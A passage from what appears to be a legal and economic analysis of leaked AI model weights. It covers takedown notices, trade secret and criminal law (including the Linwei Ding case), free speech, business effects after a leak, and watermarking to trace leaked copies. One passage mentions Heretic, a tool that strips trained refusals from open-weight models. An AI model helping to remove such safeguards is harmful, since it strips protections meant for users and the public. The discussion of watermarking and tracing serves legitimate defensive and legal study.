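The repository held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, but not the weights themselves. Meta complained of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property, which was broad enough to include the script. But helping people copy something infringes copyright only if that thing is copyrighted. Meta had already made the software for running LLaMA public, so its claim depended on copyright in the weights. Meta did not explain in the notice why it owned that copyright.

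GitHub does not normally remove other users' forks of a project unless the copyright owner lists them in the takedown notice. It makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner declares that it has reviewed a representative number and believes most of them infringe. Meta made that declaration, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, including Presser's.

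The notice made LLaMA harder to find for people who relied on GitHub. It did not affect the torrent, and anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it as long as the server hosting the weights stayed online.

It is unclear whether Presser completed a counter-notice or, if he did, what became of it. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta eventually gave up on takedowns as the model spread and people began to contest them, but they cite only Meta's original notice for this. If Presser did send a valid counter-notice, GitHub's rules would have required it to restore the repository unless Meta sued. Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak.

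Meta also complained to Hugging Face about a LLaMA page, in nearly the same words. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced that the site was investigating and asked both Meta and the page's owner to respond, publicly if possible. The page does not record a reply from Meta.

### Claude Code and Heretic

Anthropic had a clearer claim when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on March 31, 2026. Freire (2026) reports in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that the company's notices removed over 8,000 copies from GitHub. Courts have protected source code for decades, and these were apparently verbatim copies of unpublished work. But if Anthropic used the same declaration for large networks as Meta, nobody would have had to check every repository.

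Even this claim is open to challenge, because AI reportedly wrote about 90% of the code. Freire thinks Anthropic could still claim copyright in the parts its engineers wrote, and in how they selected, arranged and revised the rest. That argument is harder to make for weights, because nobody can read and rearrange billions of numbers the way an engineer can with AI-written code.

Within hours of the leak, a developer had used an AI tool to rewrite Claude Code in another programming language. The rewrite gained 100,000 stars (GitHub's version of "likes") in a day and was still available in mid-April. To have it removed, Anthropic would have to show that the rewrite copied the expression in its code and not just what the program does. Derivative models raise a similar difficulty, since further training can change every number in a weights file. If copyright does not cover the original weights,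 a derivative model cannot infringe copyright in them, however closely the two match.

A 2026 dispute involved weights that Meta itself had released. Heretic is a free software project that removes trained refusals from open-weight models. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*, the project received a legal notice from a company representing Meta and then deleted its versions of Llama from every weights repository it controlled. Techyon is the only source for this account, and it does not make Meta's exact legal claim clear.

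The Llama weights were already public under a licence, so this was not a leak, and Meta may have been relying on the licence's terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that such licences depend largely on copyright to be enforceable. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, Meta would have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms. Heretic complied, so the dispute did not settle whether the weights are protected. Its compliance is evidence that a letter from a large company can be enough to get a model taken down, but not that Meta would have won in court.

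### Why notices do not stop torrents

A takedown notice works because a company such as GitHub controls the server, can delete the file and wants to keep its legal protection. No single company hosts the files shared through a torrent, and removing one participant leaves the rest with their copies.

Developers can send takedown notices to websites that list torrents, or to companies that rent servers to participants. These notices make the file harder to find and may slow downloads, but they do not affect someone who already has the torrent link and is downloading from people's home computers. Freire makes the same point about Claude Code, which stayed available on decentralised mirrors after GitHub removed its copies.

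The remaining option is to sue the participants in the torrent. Anyone who joins can usually see the others' internet addresses, but the developer would need a court order to identify the person behind each one, and some would live in countries where a US order has no force. Unlike a film studio suing over a film it owns, the developer would also first have to prove that copyright covers the weights.

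## Trade secret, contract and criminal law

Trade secret law gives developers a better claim than copyright does, but mainly against the people who took the weights or first published them. Once a file has spread widely, its contents are no longer secret, and someone who copies it later will rarely be liable. A release agreement binds only those who accepted it. Criminal law applies most clearly to intruders and to insiders who steal for profit. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or prosecution for publishing model weights, so most of the answers have to come from cases about other kinds of secrets.

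### What a developer has to prove

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law. The owner has to prove that the information is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner also has to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Trade secret law does not require a human author and can protect functional information, so the two main objections to copyright in weights do not apply.

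The weights of a closed model should easily qualify as a trade secret. Customers pay for the service because they cannot get the weights, and the model's answers do not reveal them. The developer's precautions need only be reasonable. A defendant might cite a security review that found the developer vulnerable to government hackers, but few companies could keep such hackers out.

A company can less easily claim a whole model as a trade secret if it built the model on an open one. Mistral's secret in Miqu could only have covered what its retraining added to Llama 2, and Anlatan's could only have covered what it had added to Stable Diffusion.

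A person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as hacking, bribery, deception or breach of a duty of secrecy. If a contractor copies a model and a friend posts it, the friend can therefore be liable without having signed anything. Training a similar model independently is lawful, and trade secret law also allows people to study a product to work out how it functions.

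### How many recipients a gated release can have

The law sets no limit on how many people may know a trade secret. Courts look at whether the recipients had a duty to keep it secret and whether the owner took sensible precautions. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. Disclosure to one such person can therefore do more legal damage than disclosure to a thousand people who have promised confidentiality.

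A recent criminal trial gives some idea of how many people can have access to a trade secret. Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied documents from Google, argued that they were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. He also called the company's system of confidentiality labels incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still convicted him. The comparison with a gated release is limited, however, because Google's staff work under their employer's rules and on its network, while the recipients of a gated release are outsiders who keep complete copies on their own machines.

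Releasing model weights to a few dozen vetted organisations under signed confidentiality terms would probably keep them a trade secret, but releasing them to almost anyone who fills in a form, under terms that mainly restrict commercial use, probably would not. LLaMA falls somewhere between the two because Meta screened applicants, but apparently not very strictly. Meta also gave the model to approved applicants free of charge, so a defendant could have argued that its value did not depend on secrecy. US law recognises potential as well as actual value, which would have helped Meta on that point.

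### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses much the same definition. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, must be valuable because it is secret, and must be reasonably protected. Anyone who acquires, uses or discloses it is liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it came from an unlawful disclosure.

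The directive also covers "goods" that benefit significantly from a trade secret acquired, used or disclosed unlawfully. A company that knowingly sold a model derived from stolen weights might fall under this rule, depending on whether a court treated a downloadable or hosted model as goods.

The United Kingdom adopted the directive's rules in 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU. It also has an older claim for breach of confidence, which can succeed against someone who never signed anything but knows that the information is confidential. In *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a businesswoman whose company had sold mosquito nets developed with a former employer's secrets was not liable, because she had not known that anyone was misusing them. A British student who downloaded an unlabelled model in good faith could make a similar argument.

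### *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*

The best precedent for a leaked model is a dispute over DeCSS, a program that could decrypt DVDs. Film companies encrypted DVDs with a method whose details they treated as a trade secret, and the DVD Copy Control Association licensed it to makers of players. DeCSS first appeared online on October 6, 1999, according to Quimbee's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner*, and its creator had apparently worked out the method by studying a licensed software player. About 20 days later, Andrew Bunner learned of the program from an online discussion and put a copy on his website because he thought it would be useful to Linux users.

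Bunner was therefore a mirror host in much the same position as Shawn Presser. That December, the association sued him and the operators of every other site it could find that carried the program. According to IP Litigator (2004), the trial court found that Bunner knew or had reason to know that someone had broken a licence to obtain the secret. It ordered him to stop publishing the program while the case continued.

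Three appeal rulings followed:

- In the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association v. Andrew Bunner* (2001), the judges reversed the order. They treated the program as pure speech and the order as an unconstitutional ban on publishing it.
- In the California Supreme Court's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the state's highest court disagreed. It accepted that computer code is speech, but held that a court can forbid someone to publish a trade secret if the evidence supports the claim. It sent the case back so that the lower court could check the evidence. Justice Moreno agreed about the law but would have let Bunner win at once.
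- In the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the lower court checked the evidence and reversed the order again. By the time the association asked for it, the program had spread so widely that the secret had probably gone.

In the 2004 ruling, the judges also concluded that a person who republishes information that is already public does not disclose a secret, even if they know that somebody originally obtained it wrongly. When a leak gets a lot of publicity, almost everyone who hears of the information also hears that it was wrongly obtained. The judges reasoned that if this knowledge were enough for liability, the general public could be liable for repeating the information.

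However, putting something online does not automatically end its secrecy. The court accepted that a secret may survive a posting that is obscure, brief or otherwise limited. A court might therefore still protect leaked weights if nobody has noticed the public link to them.

*Bunner* was a state case about a temporary order, and a federal court applying the 2016 act would not have to follow it. The facts also differ, since a person can read and explain how a DVD's encryption works but cannot learn billions of weights by reading them. That difference probably would not help a developer much, because weights are valuable only while others cannot get the file, and that value is gone once anyone can download it.

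### After publication

The taker and the first publisher remain liable for destroying the secret. US courts can award the developer its losses, plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in those losses. For wilful and malicious misappropriation, the court can add up to twice that amount. If a court put the developer's loss at $10 million, a malicious publisher could owe $30 million and possibly legal fees. Few employees or hobbyists could pay that, so a developer might win the case and recover very little.

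EU law explicitly distinguishes publishers from later recipients. If the information stops being secret, a defendant can ask the court to lift an order forbidding its use, unless that defendant was responsible for the disclosure.

The liability of downloaders and mirror hosts depends largely on when they act. Someone who downloads the file in the first hour, from a thread where it is openly described as stolen, may be acquiring a secret that still exists. A month later, after thousands of people have downloaded it, there is probably no secret left to misappropriate. No court has decided when leaked weights stop being secret. Bunner posted his copy 20 days after DeCSS appeared. Presser set up his mirror of LLaMA within about a day of finding Meta's link, when the torrent was already public but far fewer people had the model, so his defence would have been somewhat weaker than Bunner's.

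Even an early downloader might owe little in damages. If a company got the weights three days before they became widely available, a court might value the misuse as a three-day advantage over competitors. The company's liability would be much greater if it had received them privately six months before publication.

US law has a separate rule for trade secrets disclosed by accident. If an employee uploads the wrong file and the developer announces the mistake the next morning, someone who reads the announcement and then republishes the file may be liable. A start-up that had already built a product on the file, with no reason to suspect a mistake, has a better defence because it changed its position before learning of the error. A defendant could also argue that the developer failed to protect the secret reasonably, since it published the file itself.

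Large hosting companies have an additional defence in the United States under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims about what their users post. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as intellectual property law for this purpose. In 2018 a federal court in Massachusetts used that rule to dismiss a trade secret claim against Glassdoor, a site for reviews of employers. This helps to explain why developers send copyright notices about weights even though their copyright is doubtful, because a host can lose its legal protection by ignoring a copyright notice but perhaps not by ignoring a trade secret complaint.

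After a model's weights are published, the developer can still protect trade secrets that are not in the published file, such as its training data, its training code and the results of failed experiments. But researchers may be able to infer some of this information from the weights.

### Breach of the release agreement

A recipient who publishes weights after promising to keep them private has broken a contract. The developer must prove a valid agreement, a breach and a loss, but not that the weights were secret or that copyright covers them. Breach of contract is the simplest claim in most gated releases, though it does not apply to Presser or anyone else who never dealt with the developer.

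US copyright law can also block a contract claim. Some courts refuse to enforce a term that merely forbids copying something copyright does not protect, because Congress decided what people may copy. A promise of confidentiality should be safer, because it creates a duty of secrecy, which copyright law does not cover, and courts have long enforced such promises. A developer planning a gated release therefore has good reason to ask recipients for an explicit promise of confidentiality.

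A company that accepts model weights under a contract is normally responsible if its staff breach the terms, even if managers knew nothing about it. Mistral could probably have made such a claim against the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, depending on their agreement. But suing an early customer would have been bad for business, and Mistral had newer models to sell.

Contract damages compensate the developer rather than punish the recipient. A developer that gave its model away for research may have difficulty proving a loss. The agreement can set damages in advance, but US courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the harm.

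Developers have shown little interest in taking legal action. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no developer had yet sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. A lawsuit would have forced Meta or Mistral to describe its precautions publicly, and Meta would first have had to identify the recipient.

### Federal crimes

The main US offences differ mostly in what the defendant intended.

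| Offence | What prosecutors have to prove | Maximum for an individual, per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | The defendant knowingly took, copied, received or passed on a trade secret, meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer harm | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | The defendant knowingly did one of these things, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent working for one | 15 years and $5 million |
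| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. § 1030) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer, or a part of one, without authorisation and obtained information | Usually 1 year for a first offence, or 5 if the information is worth over $5,000 or the aim was financial gain |

Courts can set higher fines where the gain or loss was larger. Attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret is also a crime.

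US law on trade secret theft once had a gap that would have mattered for hosted models. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because the bank used the software internally and did not sell it. Later that year Congress extended the law to secrets related to a service as well as a product. The wording now clearly covers a company that sells access to a model but never the file.

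Economic benefit is harder to prove when the weights are published for free, because a leaker who wants nothing in return can deny having an economic aim. Prosecutors could answer that the law covers a benefit to anyone other than the owner, and that downloaders get for free what they would otherwise have to buy. This argument seems the stronger one when the developer charges for the model, but it is less convincing for a research model with no price. No court has had to decide the question for model weights.

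Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign government, but not an economic benefit. Someone who posts a leading closed model on a public torrent may well realise that foreign intelligence services will download it. It is an open question whether this amounts to "knowing" that the act will benefit a foreign government. If it does, almost any public leak of an important model could be economic espionage, so a court would have good reason to demand firmer evidence.

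The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the attack on NovelAI's server but not the typical leak from a gated release. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An approved researcher who downloads the weights normally and later posts them therefore has not broken it, although an employee who opens a restricted folder without permission may have done so.

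Presser's use of Meta's private link is harder to classify, because the link worked for anyone who had it. Andrew Auernheimer's case might have clarified whether using an unprotected web address counts as breaking in. He was convicted over a scheme that collected iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T by guessing web addresses, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, and it left the question open.

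English law has no general offence of stealing information. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a court held that a student who had looked at an exam paper in advance had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information is not property under the law of theft. Hacking is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. An insider in London who leaked weights out of idealism, using only access they already had, might be easier to sue than to prosecute.

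### The Linwei Ding case

The most relevant trial so far, Ding's, concerned the infrastructure for training models. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year.

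Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets and divided them into seven categories. These documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets it described did not include any model's weights.

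While copying the documents, Ding was in talks in mid-2022 to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. While Ding was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents from the cloud to his own computer. Google locked him out of its network after learning that he had presented his company to investors in China.

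A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors added the espionage charges in February 2025, so that each category of secrets supported one count of theft and one of espionage. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the law requires neither foreign sponsorship nor disclosure of the secrets.

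On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. His lawyer had stressed of the documents that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", and Ding did not publish them either. The theft convictions show that copying with the required intent can be enough.

Judge Chhabria then ruled on the verdict in two stages. On June 29 he refused to acquit Ding outright or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The judge put off deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

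Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 the judge ruled that the evidence could not support Ding's espionage convictions, but left the seven theft convictions in place. The problem was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, while their evidence of his interest in working with Chinese government bodies came from September to December 2023. They argued that his December download was part of the same continuing crime. The judge had doubted this at an earlier hearing because they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

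MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports the judge as saying that even the later evidence suggested only that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is different from stealing for that government.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Either amount is a tiny fraction of the maximum fine, and the prison term was far below the ten years available on each count. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, who pleaded guilty to taking a file about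 self-driving cars from Google, received 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The president pardoned him before he served any of the prison term.

AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

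The US government has used sanctions against people it cannot easily prosecute. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme that had invested in it and three related entities. It relied on a 2022 law against foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used this law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies. A foreign company that built a business on stolen weights could conceivably be a target too, even if it did not help steal them.

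Prosecutors would find it harder to prove an economic motive against an idealist who publishes weights than against Ding, because the idealist has no start-up to finance. But publication destroys the secret completely, whereas Google kept control of its secrets after Ding's theft. US sentencing guidelines tie the recommended sentence to the loss, which could be enormous if the published model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

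### Whistleblower immunity

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal.

Posting weights on a public website meets none of these conditions. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the file, and it applies only to suspected violations of law, so an employee who considers a model dangerous but lawful may not qualify. Officials usually do not need the weights to investigate. An employee could give them test results or internal messages and tell them which files to demand from the company. California's 2025 law on advanced AI similarly protects certain employees who report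 serious safety risks to the authorities or within the company, but not those who publish.

European rules are more generous to whistleblowers. The Trade Secrets Directive exempts someone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The EU's separate whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public. But the whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, and a few pages of evidence would nearly always reveal it with less damage than a working copy of the model. The case for releasing weights would be strongest if the model itself was the evidence, for example because it had a hidden function that the developer denied. Even then, a court would ask why the whistleblower had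 not given the file to a regulator.

### Free speech

A publisher who did not take the weights might rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case. Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute, and a radio host, Frederick Vopper, played the tape on air. Vopper had reason to know that the recording was illegal but had no part in making it. The court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because the information was true, Vopper had obtained it lawfully, and it concerned a public issue.

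*Bartnicki* helps mirror hosts more than takers, who cannot say they obtained the file lawfully, and the majority expressly declined to decide whether the same protection would extend to trade secrets. When Bunner raised free speech, the California Supreme Court answered that the technical details of DVD encryption were not a matter of public concern, even though people were publicly debating copy protection. A court could say the same of weights, because although the public may have a great interest in what a model can do, a journalist can report that without publishing the file.

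It is also doubtful that weights are speech at all. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. US courts have protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. In Rozenshtein's view, weights do not communicate in that way, because people give them to a computer to run and hardly anyone could learn anything by reading the numbers. Rozenshtein rejects only a general right, so the First Amendment could still bar a rule that restricted weights in order to suppress particular opinions.

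There are decent arguments that free speech law protects the distribution of weights. Researchers study weights with software to find out how a model represents facts or makes decisions, and they share models so that others can check their findings. People also use models to write and to get information, so a ban on distributing weights might burden speech even if the numbers express nothing, much as a ban on printing presses would. In 2001, in another case about DeCSS, a federal appeals court accepted that a program does not lose all protection as speech just because a computer has to run it.

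These replies would help a developer resisting a government ban on open-weight models more than they would help someone who leaks a closed one. In that second DeCSS case, the court treated the program as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. Under *Bunner*, too, a court can probably forbid the publication of weights while they are secret, even if they are speech. Once they are public, the defendant has a good defence without the First Amendment. A recipient who signed a confidentiality agreement has the weakest free speech argument. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that newspapers could be sued for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret, even though the name was true and newsworthy.

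### Who could be liable for what

The table applies mainly US law. No court appears to have applied any of these rules to someone who published weights. "Untested" marks points that remain unclear even from cases about other kinds of secrets.

| Body of law | Taker | First publisher | Mirror host | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret (civil) | Liable after using improper means or breaking a duty of secrecy | Liable if they knew or had reason to know of the breach | Possibly liable early on; probably not once the file is widespread. The turning point is untested | As for a mirror host, with smaller damages likely |
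| Contract | Liable if they accepted the terms | Liable only if they accepted the terms | Usually not liable | Usually not liable |
| Theft of trade secrets (criminal) | Guilty if they meant someone else to profit and the owner to suffer; a purely idealistic motive is untested | Possible; free publication is untested | Untested, and doubtful once the secret has gone | Unlikely for personal use; untested for early commercial use |
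| Economic espionage | Guilty only with proof that they intended or knew a foreign government would benefit | Public posting with that knowledge is untested | Untested | Unlikely unless acting for a foreign government |
| Computer intrusion | Guilty if they broke in; probably not if they had permission to download the file | Not guilty unless they also broke in | Not guilty for hosting alone; use of someone else's private link is untested | Not guilty for downloading from a public page |
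| Copyright in the weights | Untested; the developer's claim is probably weak | Untested | Untested, though hosts usually obey notices | Untested |

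## What follows for the developer

A leak ends a developer's exclusive control of one model but leaves most of its business intact. Meta, Mistral and Anlatan released better models after their leaks, and none is known to have lost a large share of its income. The LLaMA leak probably made Meta more willing to release Llama 2 openly, although some people at the company had wanted an open release from the start. Large developers now have legal duties to protect their weights, but US state laws mostly do not require them to report a leak that injures nobody.

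### What a developer loses and what it keeps

After a leak, the developer is no longer the only source of the model. It loses the trade secret in the weights, much of its control over the model's price, and the ability to cut off people who use the model in ways it forbids. It keeps its staff, training data, computers and any newer model, as well as customers who need a licence, technical support or a service they don't have to maintain themselves.

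The cost of a leak depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month and the developer will replace it a year after launch. If a leak reduces the model's remaining income by a fifth, a leak after two months costs $20 million, and one after ten months costs $4 million. The one-fifth loss is an invented figure. It would probably be lower for a model sold to banks, which avoid legal risk, than for one sold to hobbyists.

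Lawful competitors may push prices down more than a leaked file that most companies dare not use. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that open-weight models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without "paying frontier-model prices". Microsoft sells cloud computing and gains when more people run models, but its argument about price is sound. A closed developer faces that pressure whether or not anyone leaks its weights.

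### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. Most companies could use the new model commercially. The timing alone doesn't show that the leak led to this decision, because Meta might have released its next model openly anyway.

The best evidence that the leak mattered comes from *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised the company's leaders. Developers wrote to him, to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and to the chief technology officer, urging Meta to open the model. Those messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated whether to release the next model. Some executives worried about legal trouble if someone used it for hacking, and others asked how Meta would charge for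 something it had given away. Zuckerberg eventually made the decision himself.

But people at Meta had argued for openness before the leak. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), LeCun had long told Zuckerberg that open release would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up. The researchers who built LLaMA, then called Genesis, wanted to release it as open source. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, and its chief legal officer warned that open release could draw regulators' attention. Meta had also just withdrawn Galactica, an openly released science model, after three days of criticism. LeCun said Meta restricted LLaMA because of that criticism.

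The New York Times also reports that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and received more than 100,000 requests. Demand would therefore have been strong even without the leak, though some applicants may have heard of the model because of the leak.

The leak seems to have strengthened an existing argument for openness. It showed that outsiders would build on the model, and it weakened the case for restricting the next one, since restricting this one had failed. But both accounts rely on people inside Meta, and LeCun had favoured openness throughout, so he had some reason to remember the public response as decisive. Guzman reported that Meta was already saying within days of the leak that it would not end its open research.

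Releasing Llama 2 openly gave Meta back some legal control because the model came with terms, whereas people who used the leaked LLaMA had often not agreed to any. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a clause that Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

In 2023 Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to reconsider its open-source strategy if AI became superintelligent, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. Dotan (2026) reported that Meta had pulled back from that strategy by June 2026, when other American companies were worried about how to make money from open models.

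### Outside work built on LLaMA

VentureBeat (2023) credits the leak with a flurry of derivative models. TheSequence's *The LLama Effect* mentions ColossalChat, which included a complete set of tools for training a chatbot on human ratings, and says the leak may have been one of the biggest sparks of innovation in open language models. Neither article shows where each team got its weights. Vicuna's developers, from Berkeley and other universities, at first published only the differences between their chatbot's weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's licence. Users had to supply the original weights themselves, and the leaked copy worked as well as an authorised one.

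Meta benefited from some of the work volunteers did on LLaMA. Much of the software they wrote for running it on ordinary computers later ran Llama 2 with modest changes, because the two models had similar designs. A company with its own products to improve can use such work, while one that earns its money by selling access to a model gets a cheaper competitor.

Competitors noticed too. In May 2023 an internal memo by a Google engineer leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The memo was about how quickly open developers were gaining ground with LLaMA, according to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*. The memo is good evidence of what one engineer thought, but Google went on selling closed models.

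Habibi (2025) found that GitHub activity among people working on language models rose by 40 to 140% after LLaMA came out, but acknowledges that the evidence for a causal link is weak. OpenAI let other companies build ChatGPT into their programs from March 1, 2023, and launched GPT-4 two weeks later, which could also have increased activity. The leak came about a week after LLaMA's gated release, so it is very hard to separate their effects. No economic study appears to have isolated the leak's effect on Meta's income or strategy.

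Habibi's theoretical model gives a reason Meta might gain from openness. It predicts that a developer is most likely to open a language model when it owns a moderate share of the applications that can use one. A developer with a very small share has few products to improve, while a very large share leaves few outsiders to contribute. Meta owned several huge applications but far from all those that could use a language model, so it fits the prediction reasonably well.

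### Mistral and Anlatan after their leaks

Miqu competed with Mistral Medium, the company's strongest paid model at the time, and beat it in some early user tests, according to The Decoder. Even so, Mistral made no public effort to remove Miqu. Its chief executive stressed the progress the company had made since training Miqu, and The Decoder expected a stronger model from Mistral soon.

Mistral launched Mistral Large on February 26, 2024, less than a month after confirming the leak. It announced a distribution deal with Microsoft the same day and raised about €600 million in June. The leak did not ruin the company, though Mistral might have sold more or raised money on better terms without it.

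Mistral's mild response was probably sensible. A fight over an old model would have drawn more attention to the file and embarrassed a customer, and Mistral depended on the goodwill of developers who used its open models. A company whose only good model had just leaked would have found it harder to joke about the leak.

Anlatan was closer to that position, because NovelAI's image generator was three days old when the files leaked. The company still sold subscriptions, and it released a much improved third version in November 2023. Subscribers got the newer model and a working website, and they did not need a graphics card. Many people who used the leaked files in China could not easily have subscribed, so their use cost Anlatan less than one would expect from the number of copies.

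Anlatan is a private company and has not published subscriber figures that would settle the question. It later released the weights of its oldest anime model, which suggests that the model had little commercial value left by then, but newer models would have made it obsolete even without a leak.

### How a developer can trace a leaked copy

The easiest way to trace a leak is to send each recipient a different download link. Judging by the LLaMA case, this identifies the source only if the leaker publishes the link along with the weights. A mark in the weights themselves, by contrast, stays with every copy.

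*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls any feature that identifies a model a "fingerprint". Some fingerprints occur without anyone adding them. A developer can check for these by comparing the weights in a suspect file with its own, or by asking both models the same questions and looking for shared peculiarities. These comparisons can show that the file came from the developer's model, but if every recipient got identical weights, they cannot show whose copy leaked.

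To tell recipients apart, the developer has to alter each copy slightly. It can adjust some of the weights so that together they encode a number, or train the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Twelve binary digits are enough to give 4,096 recipients a different number each. According to Xu and colleagues, the developer must be able to read the mark reliably, and others must not be able to find it easily. The mark must also survive further training and merging, not make the model worse, and not appear by chance in unrelated models. These aims conflict, because a stronger mark is more likely to survive but is also easier to notice and more likely to affect the model's answers.

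Suppose each recipient's copy gives expected replies to ten secret prompts, and an unmarked model has a 1% chance of giving any one of those replies. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten match by accident is 1 in 10^20. After someone has trained the leaked model further, perhaps only four prompts still work. The probability that at least four of ten match by accident is about two in a million. If the developer checks the file against the prompts of 4,000 recipients, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.8%. That is strong evidence, but a developer should want more before accusing anybody.

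Even a perfect watermark match shows only which copy was published, not who published it. The recipient of that copy may be a laboratory where 30 people had access to it, or a company that hackers broke into. In its statement, Mistral blamed a customer's employee. A watermark alone could hardly have shown that, so Mistral presumably asked the customer.

Tracing makes recipients more careful before a leak and, after one, shows the developer whose access to end and whom to sue. It cannot recall copies already in circulation, because a fingerprint cannot turn the model off.

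### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. In a summary of the same name, Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
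|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
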